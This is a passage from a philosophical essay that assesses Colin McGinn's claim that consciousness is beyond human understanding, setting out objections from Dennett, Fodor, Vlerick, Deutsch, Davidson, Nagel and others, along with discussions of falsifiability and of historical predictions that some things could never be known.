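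McGinn then considers a looser method, in which scientists may introduce any concept they need to explain what they observe. He thinks this fails too, because what they observe in a brain is physical, and everything physical has a purely physical explanation. Scientists can explain the movements of a brain's chemicals without mentioning consciousness, so they never need to introduce the property that explains consciousness.

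Pérez answers that physicists and chemists did not form the concepts of energy, spin and valence (the number of bonds an atom can form) by analogy with things in space. Arias Domínguez adds that Einstein formed his concept of space-time from abstract geometry, not by extending anything he had perceived. He also accuses McGinn of assuming what he set out to prove, since the homogeneity principle nearly restates his conclusion. De Léon observes that the principle looks much like Hume's doctrine, which McGinn rejects, that concepts ultimately depend on what people can perceive.

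These examples seem to me decisive against the idea that new concepts must resemble what people perceive.

They count less against the looser version, because scientists introduced energy, spin and valence to explain physical observations, as McGinn says scientists do.

The looser version has a different weakness. McGinn concludes that people could not arrive at P by studying "the brain alone", but researchers scan people's brains and also ask them what they see or remember, and they want to explain how the two sets of results fit together. Arias Domínguez notes, for example, that memory researchers design experiments around the difference between conscious and unconscious memory. He also points out that electricity and magnetism seemed unrelated until experiments by Ørsted and Faraday connected them and Maxwell supplied the theory.

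McGinn examines introspection and perception separately, but a new concept might come from trying to connect them. He can hardly object to this in principle, because he argues in the same paper that people can see an intelligible connection between two things that they know through different faculties, such as touch and sight. Nobody has yet found the concept that would connect brain and experience, but McGinn's argument does not rule out looking for it in this way.

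### Why more intelligence would not help

If McGinn's argument works, it applies however clever people become, so he expects that larger frontal lobes would not help our descendants. Our descendants would think faster and remember more, but they would still start from perception and introspection.

McGinn even suspects that the missing theory is simple. Consciousness appeared early in evolution and is found across the animal kingdom, while language came late and seems more complicated. Yet people have made some progress in explaining language and, he thinks, none in explaining consciousness. He writes that "it is not the size of the problem but its type" that defeats us. Following Chomsky, he suggests that whatever makes people good at understanding matter may also make them bad at understanding minds.

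*Too hard for our kind of mind*, Fodor's review of McGinn's book in the London Review of Books, summarizes the view as saying that either we are not smart enough or we are "smart in the wrong way", and adds that these may amount to the same thing. For McGinn they are different, because more time or a bigger memory might help a person who isn't smart enough to follow a proof, but wouldn't help someone who lacked the right kind of concept. McGinn's argument therefore doesn't support the popular idea that a being like us, but far more intelligent, would see the answer.

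A mind that might solve the problem would think about brains and experiences the way people think about numbers, without relying on perception or introspection. McGinn can just about make sense of such a mind and suggests that God's might be like this, but he leaves open whether any possible mind could do it. People already think this way about numbers, but McGinn would presumably say that they can't extend it to the brain, because mathematics explains nothing about the brain until somebody connects the two, and people know about brains only through their senses.

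### Whether the solution would still be natural

In *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, Demircioğlu (2016) argues that McGinn's reasons undermine his own first premise. P explains consciousness, and McGinn holds that no spatial property could do that, so P is not spatial. But McGinn dismisses Descartes's dualism, which makes the mind a separate substance outside space, as supernatural. If dualism is supernatural because it appeals to something non-spatial, then P is supernatural too.

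A related difficulty is how P could explain anything. The kind of explanation McGinn has in mind requires a property that brain states and conscious states share, and a non-spatial property seems to have too little in common with brain tissue to fill that role. Demircioğlu agrees that there could be a natural solution that humans cannot reach. He objects only that McGinn's reason for thinking we cannot reach it is also a reason for thinking it isn't natural.

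Işıkgil (2023), in *Pseudo-Mysterianism of Colin McGinn*, defends McGinn on this point, although she rejects his overall view. She cites a later book in which he says that consciousness only seems non-spatial. In his view, space is different from how people conceive it, and consciousness fits into space as it really is. He speculates that the universe had no space before the Big Bang and that something of that earlier state survives in brains. This view differs from Descartes's because it keeps consciousness inside the natural world.

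However, if P belongs to space as it really is, McGinn has shown at most that P is not among the spatial properties people recognize today. Physicists have changed their concept of space before, when they accepted relativity. McGinn would need a further argument that they could not change it again in the way the problem requires.

Işıkgil objects, as Hanson and Whiteley did before her, that P was meant to connect the brain with consciousness but leaves two connections to explain, one between the brain and P and another between P and consciousness. McGinn can reply that both would be obvious to a mind that grasped P, but the only reason he can give for thinking so is his confidence that a natural explanation exists.

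Fodor doubted that such an explanation would be worth having, and asked in the London Review of Books how an explanation that only God could follow would differ from no explanation at all. He thought our only notion of explanation is of explanation for us. This seems too strong. Monkeys will never understand electrons, but the behaviour of electrons still explains why lightning strikes the tree the monkeys are sitting in. Fodor is more convincing when he says that McGinn's reassurance is not much comfort.

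### Understanding things as combinations of parts

In a 1993 book, McGinn proposed a more general account of what people can understand, which he called "combinatorial atomism with lawlike mappings", or CALM. He conjectured that people understand a subject by finding its basic parts and the laws by which the parts combine. For example, physicists explain objects in terms of their particles, linguists explain sentences in terms of words and grammar, and geometers build figures from lines and planes. Consciousness does not seem to be a combination of brain parts in this sense, and McGinn thought that free will, meaning, the self and knowledge cannot be explained this way either. He concluded that most of the traditional problems of philosophy are mysteries.

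Vlerick reports that Pinker finds this plausible. Pinker thinks the problems of philosophy have a peculiar all-at-once character that does not suit the human mind, which gets its power from combining things. McGinn said his view ideally needed a worked-out theory of human cognitive capacity. He admitted that this was not realistic and offered the conjecture as a "stab" at what such a theory would look like.

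Vlerick objects that sciences driven by statistics, such as economics, climate science and epidemiology, do not appear to fit the pattern. Climate science is a doubtful example, since its models divide the atmosphere into boxes and apply physical laws to each. Epidemiology is a better one, since researchers established that smoking causes lung cancer well before anybody could trace the mechanism. McGinn might answer that they did not understand the connection until they knew the mechanism, but he would then have to admit that people can discover important truths about things they do not understand.

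Pérez also objects that McGinn blames the phenomena, by saying that consciousness and free will cannot be broken into parts in the right way, although his official view is that there is nothing special about them. This is not quite fair to McGinn, because a phenomenon need not be unusual for our minds to be unsuited to understanding it.

Her other objection is harder to answer. McGinn thinks people have a built-in intuitive physics and intuitive psychology to help them cope with everyday life. Physicists outgrew intuitive physics by inventing new concepts, so McGinn needs to explain why nobody could outgrow intuitive psychology in the same way. He cannot say that minds are a less natural subject than matter, because he insists that they are not.

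McGinn's later writings make the contrast between matter and mind even harder to maintain. One thesis in *Mysterianism Revisited* (McGinn, 2014) is that perhaps nothing in nature is fully intelligible to us. If so, consciousness is in the same position as gravity, which we have very good theories of even though we don't fully understand it.

### The science McGinn left out

In a review for the *Times Literary Supplement*, Dennett called McGinn's thesis "embarrassing". He did not dispute the general claim, but he was annoyed that McGinn had reached his verdict on consciousness without looking at the concepts scientists were developing to explain it.

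McGinn thought a solution would need a concept at a level between experience as it feels and the physical hardware of the brain, one that would make sense of how they are connected. He thought we probably couldn't invent such a concept. Dennett replied that McGinn had given an excellent description of the "software" or "virtual machine" level, which cognitive scientists were already using. A programmer can explain how a chess program chooses its moves without mentioning the look of the screen or the transistors in the chip, and cognitive scientists hoped to explain minds in a similar way.

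Dennett also accused McGinn of getting his facts wrong about blindsight. People with this condition have damage to the visual part of the brain and report seeing nothing in part of their field of view, but they can sometimes guess correctly what is there. McGinn wrote of a hypothetical patient who could function much like a sighted person. Dennett said that real patients usually need an experimenter to tell them when to guess and what the options are, and that they succeed only when the differences are large and simple.

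Dennett was right that nobody can rule out a set of concepts without examining it, but it is much less clear that the concepts he had in mind explain consciousness. The chess program's software explains what the computer does, and McGinn had denied that computation explains why there is any experience. Fodor agreed, though he wrote in the London Review of Books that computation was perhaps the first real insight into how minds could be part of nature, because it showed how a machine could be rational. He thought that "nobody has had any good ideas about consciousness yet". Philosophers still disagree about Dennett's view that a full account of what the brain does would leave nothing about consciousness to explain.

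### Minds with pencils and colleagues

Dennett also complained that McGinn had judged the "naked" brain. He wrote that without pencil and paper, our brains probably cannot grasp long division, let alone calculus. Vlerick develops this into a general objection to Fodor, Chomsky and McGinn. He says that judging the limits of human knowledge by the brain's innate powers is like judging what a crane can lift by the strength of its operator. Scientists build on the work of colleagues and predecessors, use writing and mathematics to handle what no one could keep in their head, and use instruments to detect what no one could see.

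Vlerick's best example is relativity. The philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that people can conceive of space and time only as independent and absolute. If Kant had been right about what people could ever think, relativity would have been unthinkable. But Einstein conceived of it using mathematics and physics that others had built up over centuries. Vlerick is willing to say that without these tools, the human mind is closed to what Einstein discovered.

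McGinn could object that the crane is the wrong comparison, because he claims that people lack a kind of concept, not that their brains are too weak. On his view, no computer will supply that concept by calculating faster. Vlerick anticipates this and replies that tools such as mathematics change how people reason as well as how much they can do. We cannot foresee future tools any more than Aristotle could have foreseen the ones that made relativity possible. Establishing closure would require showing that no possible tool would help, which none of these philosophers has tried to do.

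That is a demanding requirement, but it follows from McGinn's use of the word "never". The reply still doesn't fully answer him, because a tool's results must eventually reach a human being. The colour-blind physicist with a true theory of red light still doesn't know what red looks like. Equipment might likewise give people a true theory of consciousness that none of them found intelligible. Whether that would count as understanding consciousness depends on which of the two senses of "understand" one means.

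### What survives

McGinn has not shown that people are closed to the explanation of consciousness. The premise about concepts is the weakest part of his case, and without it the rest shows only that nobody will find P by introspecting or by observing a brain. According to Arias Domínguez, McGinn does not think he has proved the problem insoluble and sees his work as setting out an intuition for readers who may already share it. Thomas Nagel, whose work on bats inspired much of the argument, thought McGinn might be right but called his pessimism premature.

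Vlerick and Demircioğlu both accept that closure is possible, and neither gives a reason to think that human concepts, even with every available aid, must be able to capture every truth. McGinn's point about intelligence also holds on its own. If people cannot understand some truths because they lack the right kind of concept, a larger brain of the same design may not help.

McGinn's defeatism appalled de Léon when he first read the 1989 paper. He later came to value the paper for naming a problem and giving reasons why people could not solve it. He suggests trying the same method on other problems, by working out exactly what a solution requires and then checking whether human minds can supply it. The check would need a much better theory of how people form concepts than McGinn had. It is also hard to see how anyone could work out what a solution requires if that solution were beyond us.

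## Why critics call the claim a cop-out

Critics who make this charge in print mostly use other words. Dennett found McGinn's thesis embarrassing and grouped McGinn, Nagel and Fodor under the name "New Jersey Nihilism". In The Conversation, Boudry calls pronouncements about cognitive closure rash. An article on the philosophy website Integral World compares mysterians to someone who trains a racehorse and withdraws her just before the race on the grounds that she could never win. The physicist David Deutsch thinks that people who believe in truths beyond human reach might as well still believe in the Greek gods.

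Between them, critics say that nothing could refute the claim, that it fits every failure equally well, that it discourages people from looking for answers, and that it lets the supernatural back in.

### What would refute it

Anyone who explained consciousness would refute the claim that humans cannot explain it. Pinker, who bets that the problem is beyond us, admits that an unborn genius might disprove his view with a new idea. The claim that humans can never answer a particular question therefore does quite well by the standard of Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability the mark of science.

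Failure to explain something can't prove that it is beyond human understanding, because somebody might succeed next year. For the same reason, no number of failures could disprove the optimists' claim that people can explain consciousness, though one success would prove it. Critics who complain about unfalsifiable claims are therefore defending one themselves when they say that people can explain consciousness.

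Mysterians need to specify whose success in explaining consciousness would count against their claim. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010), an essay on the limits of physics, says that the human brain "in its present form" will be unable to solve some problems, but that evolution or deliberate design might improve it. If people with redesigned brains explained consciousness, a mysterian could reply that the claim had always been limited to brains like ours.

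It is also hard to say what would count as an answer. In a 1993 book, McGinn sorted philosophers' responses to problems like consciousness into four kinds, with the acronym DIME, which Vlerick and Boudry spell out. Some philosophers Domesticate the problem, for example by saying that pain is just a certain brain state. Others call consciousness Irreducible, a basic fact that nothing further explains. Others make it Magical, as Descartes's followers do when they put the mind outside nature. The rest Eliminate the problem by denying that consciousness exists. McGinn thinks all four responses fail, and that philosophers who believe one of them has solved the problem are deluded.

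It is hard to imagine a proposal that McGinn could not put under one of these headings. If a neuroscientist published a complete theory of consciousness tomorrow, he could call it one more attempt to domesticate the problem. *Consciousness and Its Objects*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of McGinn's book of that name, shows why this is a problem. McGinn suggests at one point that mental states might reduce to something that is not fully objective in the usual sense. The reviewer replies that this would be a reduction like any other, since scientific reductions commonly involve rethinking the concepts concerned. If the reviewer is right, the correct theory might look just like the theories McGinn tells his readers to reject.

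McGinn says that people can never have the true theory, but Vlerick and Boudry find that he argues mostly from how baffling the problem feels. People might one day have a true theory that still baffled them. That should refute McGinn's claim, but if he judged theories by whether they cured his bafflement, he would count this one as a failure and could go on making the claim.

Dennett noticed other ways McGinn protects himself from criticism. McGinn predicted that many readers would find his thesis incredible, and wrote that it would be hard to believe even if it were true, so a reader's disbelief can hardly count against it. Dennett also counted seven uses of "seem" in two crucial pages, and remarked that nobody can quarrel with a report of how things seem to its author. Arias Domínguez goes further, saying that because McGinn offers an intuition instead of an argument, no one can reject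 his conclusion by attacking his premises. This overstates how protected McGinn is, because his 1989 paper does have premises.

It is sometimes reasonable to reject answers in advance. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual-motion machines or attempts to square the circle (to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compasses). Nobody proved that squaring the circle was impossible until 1882, but the Academy had seen many bad attempts and had good reason to expect more. McGinn can likewise reasonably reject a theory of consciousness because of its faults, or because he has a well-supported account of what human minds can do. But his argument would be circular if he rejected a theory only because he thought the problem insoluble, and then counted the theory's failure as further evidence that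 the problem was insoluble.

### Two general claims that nobody can test

The general claim, that some truths are beyond humans, has no test of this kind. *Nursery Rhymes* (2025), a Do the Math blog post that compares what adults can understand with the simplified stories they tell children, makes a typical version of the claim. It asks whether human brains develop far enough to master all knowledge, and answers, "Of course not. Evidence abounds." There is abundant evidence that people are ignorant of many things now. But to refute the claim that they must always be ignorant of something, one would have to go through every truth and show that people could understand it.

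Like the general claim about human limits, many sensible claims are impossible to refute. For example, no search could refute the claim that life exists elsewhere in the universe, because there would always be another planet to check. But a probe might confirm that claim by finding life. The general claim about human limits can't be confirmed this way, because no one can exhibit an example of a truth beyond human understanding.

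Deutsch holds the opposite view, that people are "universal explainers" who can in principle understand anything that has an explanation. His view is just as hard to refute. A counterexample would have to be something that has an explanation which people cannot understand. If somebody gave us the explanation and we understood it, it would not be a counterexample. If we did not understand it, Deutsch could say that we had not worked at it for long enough, or that it was not really an explanation. Sweetly Rational's *The Structural Problems in David Deutsch's Framework and Brett Hall's Defense*, a newsletter article, complains that he has never said what would prove him wrong. If an AI system produced what looked like deep explanations, it argues, he could always dismiss them as mimicry. (A machine that kept succeeding by methods nobody could follow would at least make the dismissal harder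 to believe.)

The newsletter also rejects the defence that a philosophical claim needs no test. The claim that only persons can explain things without limit predicts what machines will and won't do, and calling it philosophy does not change that. The same applies to the mysterians' claim, which is a prediction about every future scientist.

Leaving aside truths that have no explanation, either humans can understand every truth or some truths are beyond us. One of these views must be true, so being unfalsifiable cannot be a reason to think either of them false, or we would have to reject both. Popper used falsifiability to separate science from other kinds of thinking, and did not suppose that everything outside science was false. But nobody can test these views, which is a good reason to be less sure of whichever one you hold.

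### How much a failure proves

Fodor wrote in the London Review of Books that pessimists about consciousness draw their conclusion from "a history of unremitting failure". Optimists, he wrote, reply that a good idea has sometimes transformed problems that looked hopeless. Critics of mysterianism add that the history of failure proves little, because people would also have failed if the problem were merely difficult.

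Probability theory can show how strongly a failure to answer a question suggests that the question is closed to humans. In an invented example, 100 of 200 old questions are closed and 100 are answerable, so any one of them has a 50% chance of being closed. People have tried to answer them all. They have failed on all 100 closed questions, and the answerable ones are so hard that each has a 90% chance of still being unsolved. That leaves about 190 unsolved questions, of which 100, or about 53%, are closed. Learning that a question is unsolved therefore raises the probability that it is closed only from 50% to about 53%.

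Now suppose that people would normally have solved an answerable question by this time, so that each of the 100 answerable questions has only a 10% chance of still being unsolved. About 10 of them remain, along with the 100 closed ones, so about 91% of the unsolved questions are closed. The failure to solve a question is now strong evidence that it is closed, because people would probably have solved it if it were answerable.

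The starting odds matter too. If only 20 of the 200 questions were closed, the two results would be about 11% and 53%, so even a very surprising failure would leave the probability close to one half.

Counting the years that people have spent on a question can therefore be misleading. Fermat's last theorem says that no two cubes of positive whole numbers add up to another cube, and likewise for all higher powers. Mathematicians failed to prove it for more than 350 years, until Andrew Wiles did so in the 1990s using ideas developed during the twentieth century. A mathematician in 1980 might have concluded from the earlier failures that a proof was beyond human powers. But for most of those years nobody had much chance of succeeding, so the failures were poor evidence of a limit. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* notes that science builds on earlier knowledge, so a problem that needs more time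 than has passed will still be unsolved.

People have wondered about the mind for thousands of years, but in 1991 Dennett described brain imaging as a new technology that was producing a mountain of data. If explaining consciousness requires such tools, serious attempts are only a few decades old, and the true figure is probably closer to 90% than to 10%.

A mysterian's best answer is that the failure has been unusual. Researchers working on a hard but answerable question normally make some progress, such as solving easier versions of it or at least agreeing on what a solution would look like. Fodor thought that nobody had had any good ideas about consciousness at all. If the question were answerable, a complete lack of progress would be much more surprising than a lack of success, and so would be better evidence of closure. But Dennett and McGinn disagree about whether there has been progress.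 Someone who accepts Dennett's view that cognitive scientists already have the right sort of concepts will see partial success where McGinn sees none.

### Whether it discourages research

Boudry writes that if McGinn is right that our brains are not equipped for some problems, there is "no point in even trying" to solve them. Dennett contrasts McGinn with the physicist Richard Feynman, who liked to say that nobody understands quantum physics. Feynman never said that nobody ever will, and he spent many of his last days exploring how huge parallel computers might extend physicists' imaginations.

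A discouraging claim may still be true, so the objection has force only if the speaker might be wrong. In that case, the sensible response depends on the odds and the stakes. Only something close to certainty would justify giving up on a question as important as consciousness. A person who thinks consciousness has a 53% chance of being beyond human understanding still gives research a 47% chance of making progress. Even at 91%, the attempt might be worth making. Companies keep running clinical trials even though only about one in ten of the drugs that enter them wins approval.

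McGinn's confidence bothers Boudry more than his pessimism. To say that we will never solve the problem, Boudry argues, McGinn has to know the nature of the problem, the structure of the human mind, and why a mind with that structure can never solve it. Boudry thinks McGinn knows too little about the structure of the mind, since he gives only a superficial account of the science of human thought.

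McGinn does not seem to have put many people off studying consciousness. Scientific research on it grew a great deal in the decades after his 1989 paper. In a later book that Boudry quotes, Dennett suggested that a claim like McGinn's might even help, because anyone who frames a question and says we can never answer it has raised "a topic of investigation" that may prove them wrong.

McGinn also regards the study of cognitive limits as research in its own right. In a note to his 1989 paper, he says that Chomsky envisaged a study of what our minds can and cannot do, and he describes his own work as such a study. That is a fair defence of his project, although the study would be more useful if it included experiments.

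### Whether it lets the supernatural back in

Deutsch makes this complaint in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in reply to Rees's remark about the chimpanzee that cannot understand quantum theory. If our brains are merely too slow or too forgetful, he says, computers can compensate, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. He thinks that saying other minds could understand something no computer could ever help us understand is the same as saying the world is not explicable, which amounts to an appeal to the supernatural. If we were willing to believe in a realm that only superhuman beings could explain, he says, we need never have given up the myth of Persephone, the goddess whose yearly stay in the underworld was supposed to cause winter.

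The science journalist John Horgan replied in his Scientific American article *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* that Rees's view is more scientific. He writes that we know from science that we are animals, and that natural selection designed us to reproduce, not to understand black holes. He thinks denying this is more irrational than accepting it. Each side therefore accuses the other of believing something comforting and unscientific.

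Darwin took the same thought further than Horgan does. In 1881, in a passage that Vlerick and Boudry quote, he described a "horrid doubt" about whether the convictions of a mind descended from the minds of lower animals were trustworthy at all. A doubt that broad undermines itself, because the theory of evolution it rests on is one of those convictions. Horgan needs only the weaker claim that natural selection does not guarantee unlimited understanding, and he is right about that.

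Deutsch's argument has the same gap as Fodor's remark about explanations that only God could follow. Something can have an explanation that a given creature will never understand, as monkeys will never understand the explanation of lightning. Deutsch could answer that monkeys can't explain anything, but people can, and that any creature able to explain some things can explain everything. That is a serious argument, but it depends on his theory of universal explainers, and anyone who doubts the theory has no reason to accept the charge of supernaturalism.

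McGinn has tried to distance his thesis from the supernatural. "Magical" is one of the four failures on his own list, and Vlerick and Boudry, who reject his thesis, agree that he is not proposing anything supernatural. Believing that a mind has limits, as a dog's does, doesn't make anyone a mystic. In *Consciousness Demystified*, McGinn imagines a society where respectable philosophers take consciousness to be deeply occult and "mysterian" is a term of honour. When one thinker there suggests that the mystery comes down to a limit on the human brain, the others consider him a tiresome mechanist and would never call him a mysterian.

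Fodor took little comfort from being told that something is not miraculous, because he thought this meant only that it happens. If miracles happened, he wrote, they would be part of the natural order too, since there is nowhere else for them to happen.

Deutsch has a stronger argument when he complains that beliefs about a realm beyond human explanation are arbitrary. A person who says that something is beyond our understanding and then describes it leaves no way to correct the description. The NESS, a sceptics' website, criticizes a writer who asks how atoms could create consciousness, calls it "a mystery that lies beyond science", and then argues that the mind is not physical. The site calls this "utter nonsense" and replies that consciousness is a process in the brain, not a separate thing. One can reject the writer's argument without settling what consciousness is, because if the answer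 is beyond us, we can't know that the mind isn't physical.

The same rule applies to McGinn, who says the explanation of consciousness is beyond us but that we can be sure it is natural. He can argue that everything people have explained has turned out to be natural, which is reasonable grounds for expecting consciousness to be natural too. But he does not accept the same record of successful explanations as a reason to expect that people will explain consciousness.

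Horgan also argues that physics is already running into the limits of the human mind. He says physicists accepted quantum mechanics because it works, not because it makes sense. For decades he has asked physicists what the strings in string theory are, and no one has given him a satisfactory answer. Deutsch replies that quantum mechanics makes perfect sense if we accept the many-worlds interpretation, in which a particle takes every path open to it, each in a different universe. Horgan says that hardly any other physicists find this compelling, and asks whether an explanation that convinces almost nobody is really an explanation.

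Being unpopular doesn't make an explanation false or unintelligible. Even if Horgan is right about quantum mechanics, physicists already have the theory. They lack a grasp of it, and that can change. The philosopher Robert McCauley, whom Boudry quotes, points out that people once found it just as contrary to common sense that the earth moves, that invisible organisms can kill a human being, and that solid objects are mostly empty space. Schoolchildren now learn all three without much distress, though it is not clear that quantum mechanics will become as easy to accept.

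### The record of declared limits

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people would never find out what the stars are made of. They could work out the stars' distances and movements, but they could only look at the stars, and Comte didn't see how looking could reveal their chemistry. In 1859 and 1860 two German scientists, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen, showed that each chemical element produces its own pattern of lines when a prism spreads its light into a spectrum. Kirchhoff used the dark lines in sunlight to show that the sun contains sodium, and astronomers soon applied the method to other stars. Joseph von Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of these dark lines about twenty years before Comte made his prediction, but nobody yet knew what they meant.

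Optimists can fairly use this story as a warning against the word "never". It is weaker evidence about cognitive closure, because Comte was talking about what people could observe, not what they could understand. If somebody had told him that the sun contained sodium, he would have understood.

Locke's view of matter is a better case, because Locke blamed our faculties. McGinn concedes that Locke now seems to have been wrong, although Chomsky still defends him. Kant's view of space and time is an even better case if he meant that people could never think of them in any other way, because Einstein did. These examples show that intelligent people who thought hard about the human mind have misjudged its limits. McGinn's argument is of the same general type, so he should be less confident in it.

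But the record is biased against people who declare limits. Outside mathematics, a declared limit is settled only if somebody crosses it, which proves the claim wrong. Du Bois-Reymond said in 1872 that scientists would never explain consciousness. More than 150 years later they haven't, but no one counts this as a success for him, because they still might. So even if most declared limits were real, all the settled cases would be mistakes.

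In mathematics people can prove that a limit is real, and some of those limits have stood. *Life, The Mind, and Everything* (2016) recounts how Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved in 1936 that there are mathematical problems no general procedure can solve. Turing did this before anybody had built a digital computer. In 1974 Gregory Chaitin proved that infinitely many mathematical truths are impossible to prove. (More exactly, they are impossible to prove from any one fixed set of axioms of the usual kind, and mathematicians can add new axioms.)

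These results refute the view that every declared limit is eventually overcome. They do not help the mysterian much, because they apply to every computer and every system of axioms, and not especially to people. They also show that proving something can never be done requires an exact definition of the methods allowed and a proof that none of them works, and nobody has anything like that for the human mind and consciousness.

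### Excuses and estimates

If the only evidence that a question is beyond human understanding is that nobody has answered it, the claim is an excuse unless there was good reason to expect an answer by now. The claim is more respectable when the speaker gives a reason specific to the question and treats the claim as an estimate that new evidence could change. Pinker's bet is an example, because he names the problem, suggests why our brains may be unsuited to it, and says what would make him give up his view.

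McGinn meets the first of these conditions better than Pinker does, because he gives much more detailed reasons, but he does worse on the second. Closer to Truth's *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery (Mysterianism)*, a summary that McGinn verified in June 2026, still describes the link between mind and brain as "forever beyond human understanding". His arguments might support the claim that the link is probably beyond human understanding, but not that it will be forever.

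Bringing up human limits only when one's own theory is in trouble is also an excuse. Some philosophers argue that consciousness cannot be physical, because we can conceive of a creature that is physically just like a person but has no experiences. A materialist who cannot find the mistake in this argument might say that human minds are too limited to see it. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this answer may be plausible and still irrelevant. Any physical facts we don't know about will presumably be objective, like the ones we do know, so one can restate the argument to cover them too. The reviewer compares the materialist to somebody who insists that numbers have colours. If you object that numbers don't seem to be the sort of thing that has a colour, it doesn't help to say that there may be numbers nobody has thought of yet.

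McGinn could say that the missing facts may be of a completely new sort, neither physical in the familiar sense nor mental. The reviewer doubts that this is consistent with the rest of McGinn's view, but is "quite convinced" that the solution to the problem of consciousness lies, in some sense, in our ignorance. The reviewer thinks the hard part is turning this vague idea into a detailed reply.

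## Whether a truth no human could think makes sense

Some philosophers think the general claim that some truths are beyond humans makes no sense, and so can't be true. This objection goes further than saying that nobody can test the claim, since an untestable claim may still be true. Anyone who makes the claim needs some idea of what it would be for something to be true although no human could ever think it. Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that people who try to spell out an idea of this sort fail to say anything intelligible.

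Davidson attacked the view that groups might have different "conceptual schemes", systems of basic concepts so unlike each other that one group's thoughts have no counterpart in the other's. A higher mind with thoughts no human could have would be an extreme case. He proposed to study schemes through languages. If two peoples can translate each other's languages, they share a scheme, so a scheme alien to ours would need a language we couldn't translate.

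Donald Davidson noticed that the usual examples of alien conceptual schemes tend to undermine themselves, because the writers who offer them explain the schemes in familiar terms. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf held that Hopi and English could not "be calibrated", but he used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant. The historian Thomas Kuhn wrote that scientists working in different traditions live in different worlds, but he was very good at describing the older worlds in modern terms.

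### Languages nobody could translate

Suppose explorers on another planet hear creatures making elaborate noises and, after years of work, can't translate any of them. The explorers would have to ask why they ever took the noises for a language. Davidson considers the quick answer that any evidence that we couldn't interpret the noises would also be evidence that they weren't speech. He thinks this is true but doesn't want to assume it, because that would just make translatability part of the definition of a language.

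Davidson offers some support by pointing out that speakers need beliefs and intentions, often very detailed ones. For example, we could hardly credit a creature with the belief that perseverance keeps honour bright unless we could translate its words. He admits that this doesn't settle the matter.

In his main argument, Davidson asks what could make something a language if not that it can be translated. Philosophers had suggested that a conceptual scheme either organizes the world or fits experience. Davidson replies that nobody can organize a closet without arranging the things in it, so a language that organized the world would have to pick out things much as ours does. And a set of beliefs that fits all the possible evidence is true. A scheme entirely different from ours would therefore have to be "largely true but not translatable".

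Davidson doubts that we understand truth apart from translation. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski's test for theories of truth. For every sentence in a language, the theory must yield a line such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white." The first half names the German sentence, and the second half translates it. We could never write the second half for a sentence that we could never translate.

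An interpreter wouldn't help. Davidson imagines that we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and that the Saturnians can translate Plutonian. He asks how we would know that they were translating it. If they told us so, we would have reason to wonder whether we had translated their words correctly.

Tarski's test specifies what a theory of truth written in English has to contain. It doesn't follow that a sentence is true only if somebody can write such a theory for it in English. People can also have good evidence that something is a language before they can translate it. For decades before Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B in 1952, scholars knew that the tablets from ancient Crete and Greece bore writing. Davidson could fairly answer that the scholars had already made out numbers and lists of goods, so they had begun to interpret the tablets. His answer suggests that a partly translatable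 language may be a better case for the mysterian.

### When only part of a language is untranslatable

McGinn's argument about consciousness requires only one missing concept, not a wholly alien language. Aliens who understood consciousness might have a theory of it that we couldn't translate, even if we could easily translate everything they said about the weather, arithmetic and brain surgery.

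Davidson also discusses partial failures of translation. He argues that to interpret a stranger at all, we have to start by assuming that most of the stranger's beliefs are true, a policy he calls charity. In his example, a companion sees a ketch sail by and admires the "yawl", a similar boat with its smaller mast in a different position. The companion may have misjudged where the mast is, but if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably just uses the word differently. Davidson concludes that when others think differently from us, nothing can force us to say that they have different concepts rather than different beliefs. We could therefore never be in a position to judge that their concepts were "radically different" from ours.

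But the mysterian doesn't need a radical difference. Davidson says that one language may have predicates with no match in another, and that we can make sense of such breakdowns when they are local, because we can translate the rest. Suppose we could translate nearly everything the aliens said. They told us that one untranslated word named a property of brains, and they used the theory containing it to predict, correctly every time, what a patient would feel. We would have excellent reason to think the word meant something. Davidson's method would require us to keep trying to interpret it, but wouldn't guarantee success.

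So partial translation is enough to defend McGinn's claim against the charge that it is meaningless, but not to defend the stronger idea that there are truths that have nothing in common with anything people think.

### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in chapter six of *The View from Nowhere* (1986). *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) sets out the exchange. Nagel rejects the thesis that whatever exists must be something people could possibly conceive. The word "possibly" matters because people can learn new concepts. Someone who has never seen snow may be unable to think about snow falling, but could learn to after seeing it. The dispute is about things that nobody with a mind like ours could ever learn to conceive.

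Nagel imagines people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. We can conceive of things that they can't. He then imagines people whose minds are as far above ours as ours are above the nine-year-olds', and suggests that they might conceive of things that we can't.

A philosopher among the nine-year-olds might argue, as Davidson does, that their notion of truth applies only to what they can express. She would be wrong to conclude that no truth was beyond their concepts, even if no adults existed, because what Einstein discovered about space and time was true before anybody knew it. The nine-year-olds can also talk and ask questions, so Dennett's objection that a dog can't understand the question does not apply to them.

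Edward thinks Nagel hasn't done enough to refute Davidson. Nagel never discusses the argument, based on Tarski, that Davidson gave for his view. According to Edward, Nagel only explains why it is natural to disagree with Davidson, which is like arguing against determinism (the view that earlier events fix everything that happens) by explaining why people believe in free will.

This is a fair criticism of what Nagel left out, but his example is stronger than Edward allows. If the same reasoning would lead the nine-year-olds to a false conclusion, it must contain a mistake, even if nobody has found it. Davidson would have to identify a relevant difference between them and us, or argue that their language can express everything the adults know.

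### Naming a truth and stating it

Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, explains why people can say there are truths beyond human thought without refuting themselves, even though they are thinking about those truths. He calls a fact ineffable if people can neither think it nor say it. They may still be able to say true things about it, including that they can't state it.

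A woman who finds a diary in a language she can't read may say that its last sentence is true. She may be right, but she hasn't stated what the writer stated and doesn't know what it was. Similarly, anyone can refer to McGinn's P as "whatever property of the brain explains consciousness". This description picks out P, if there is such a property, but nobody can learn from it what P is.

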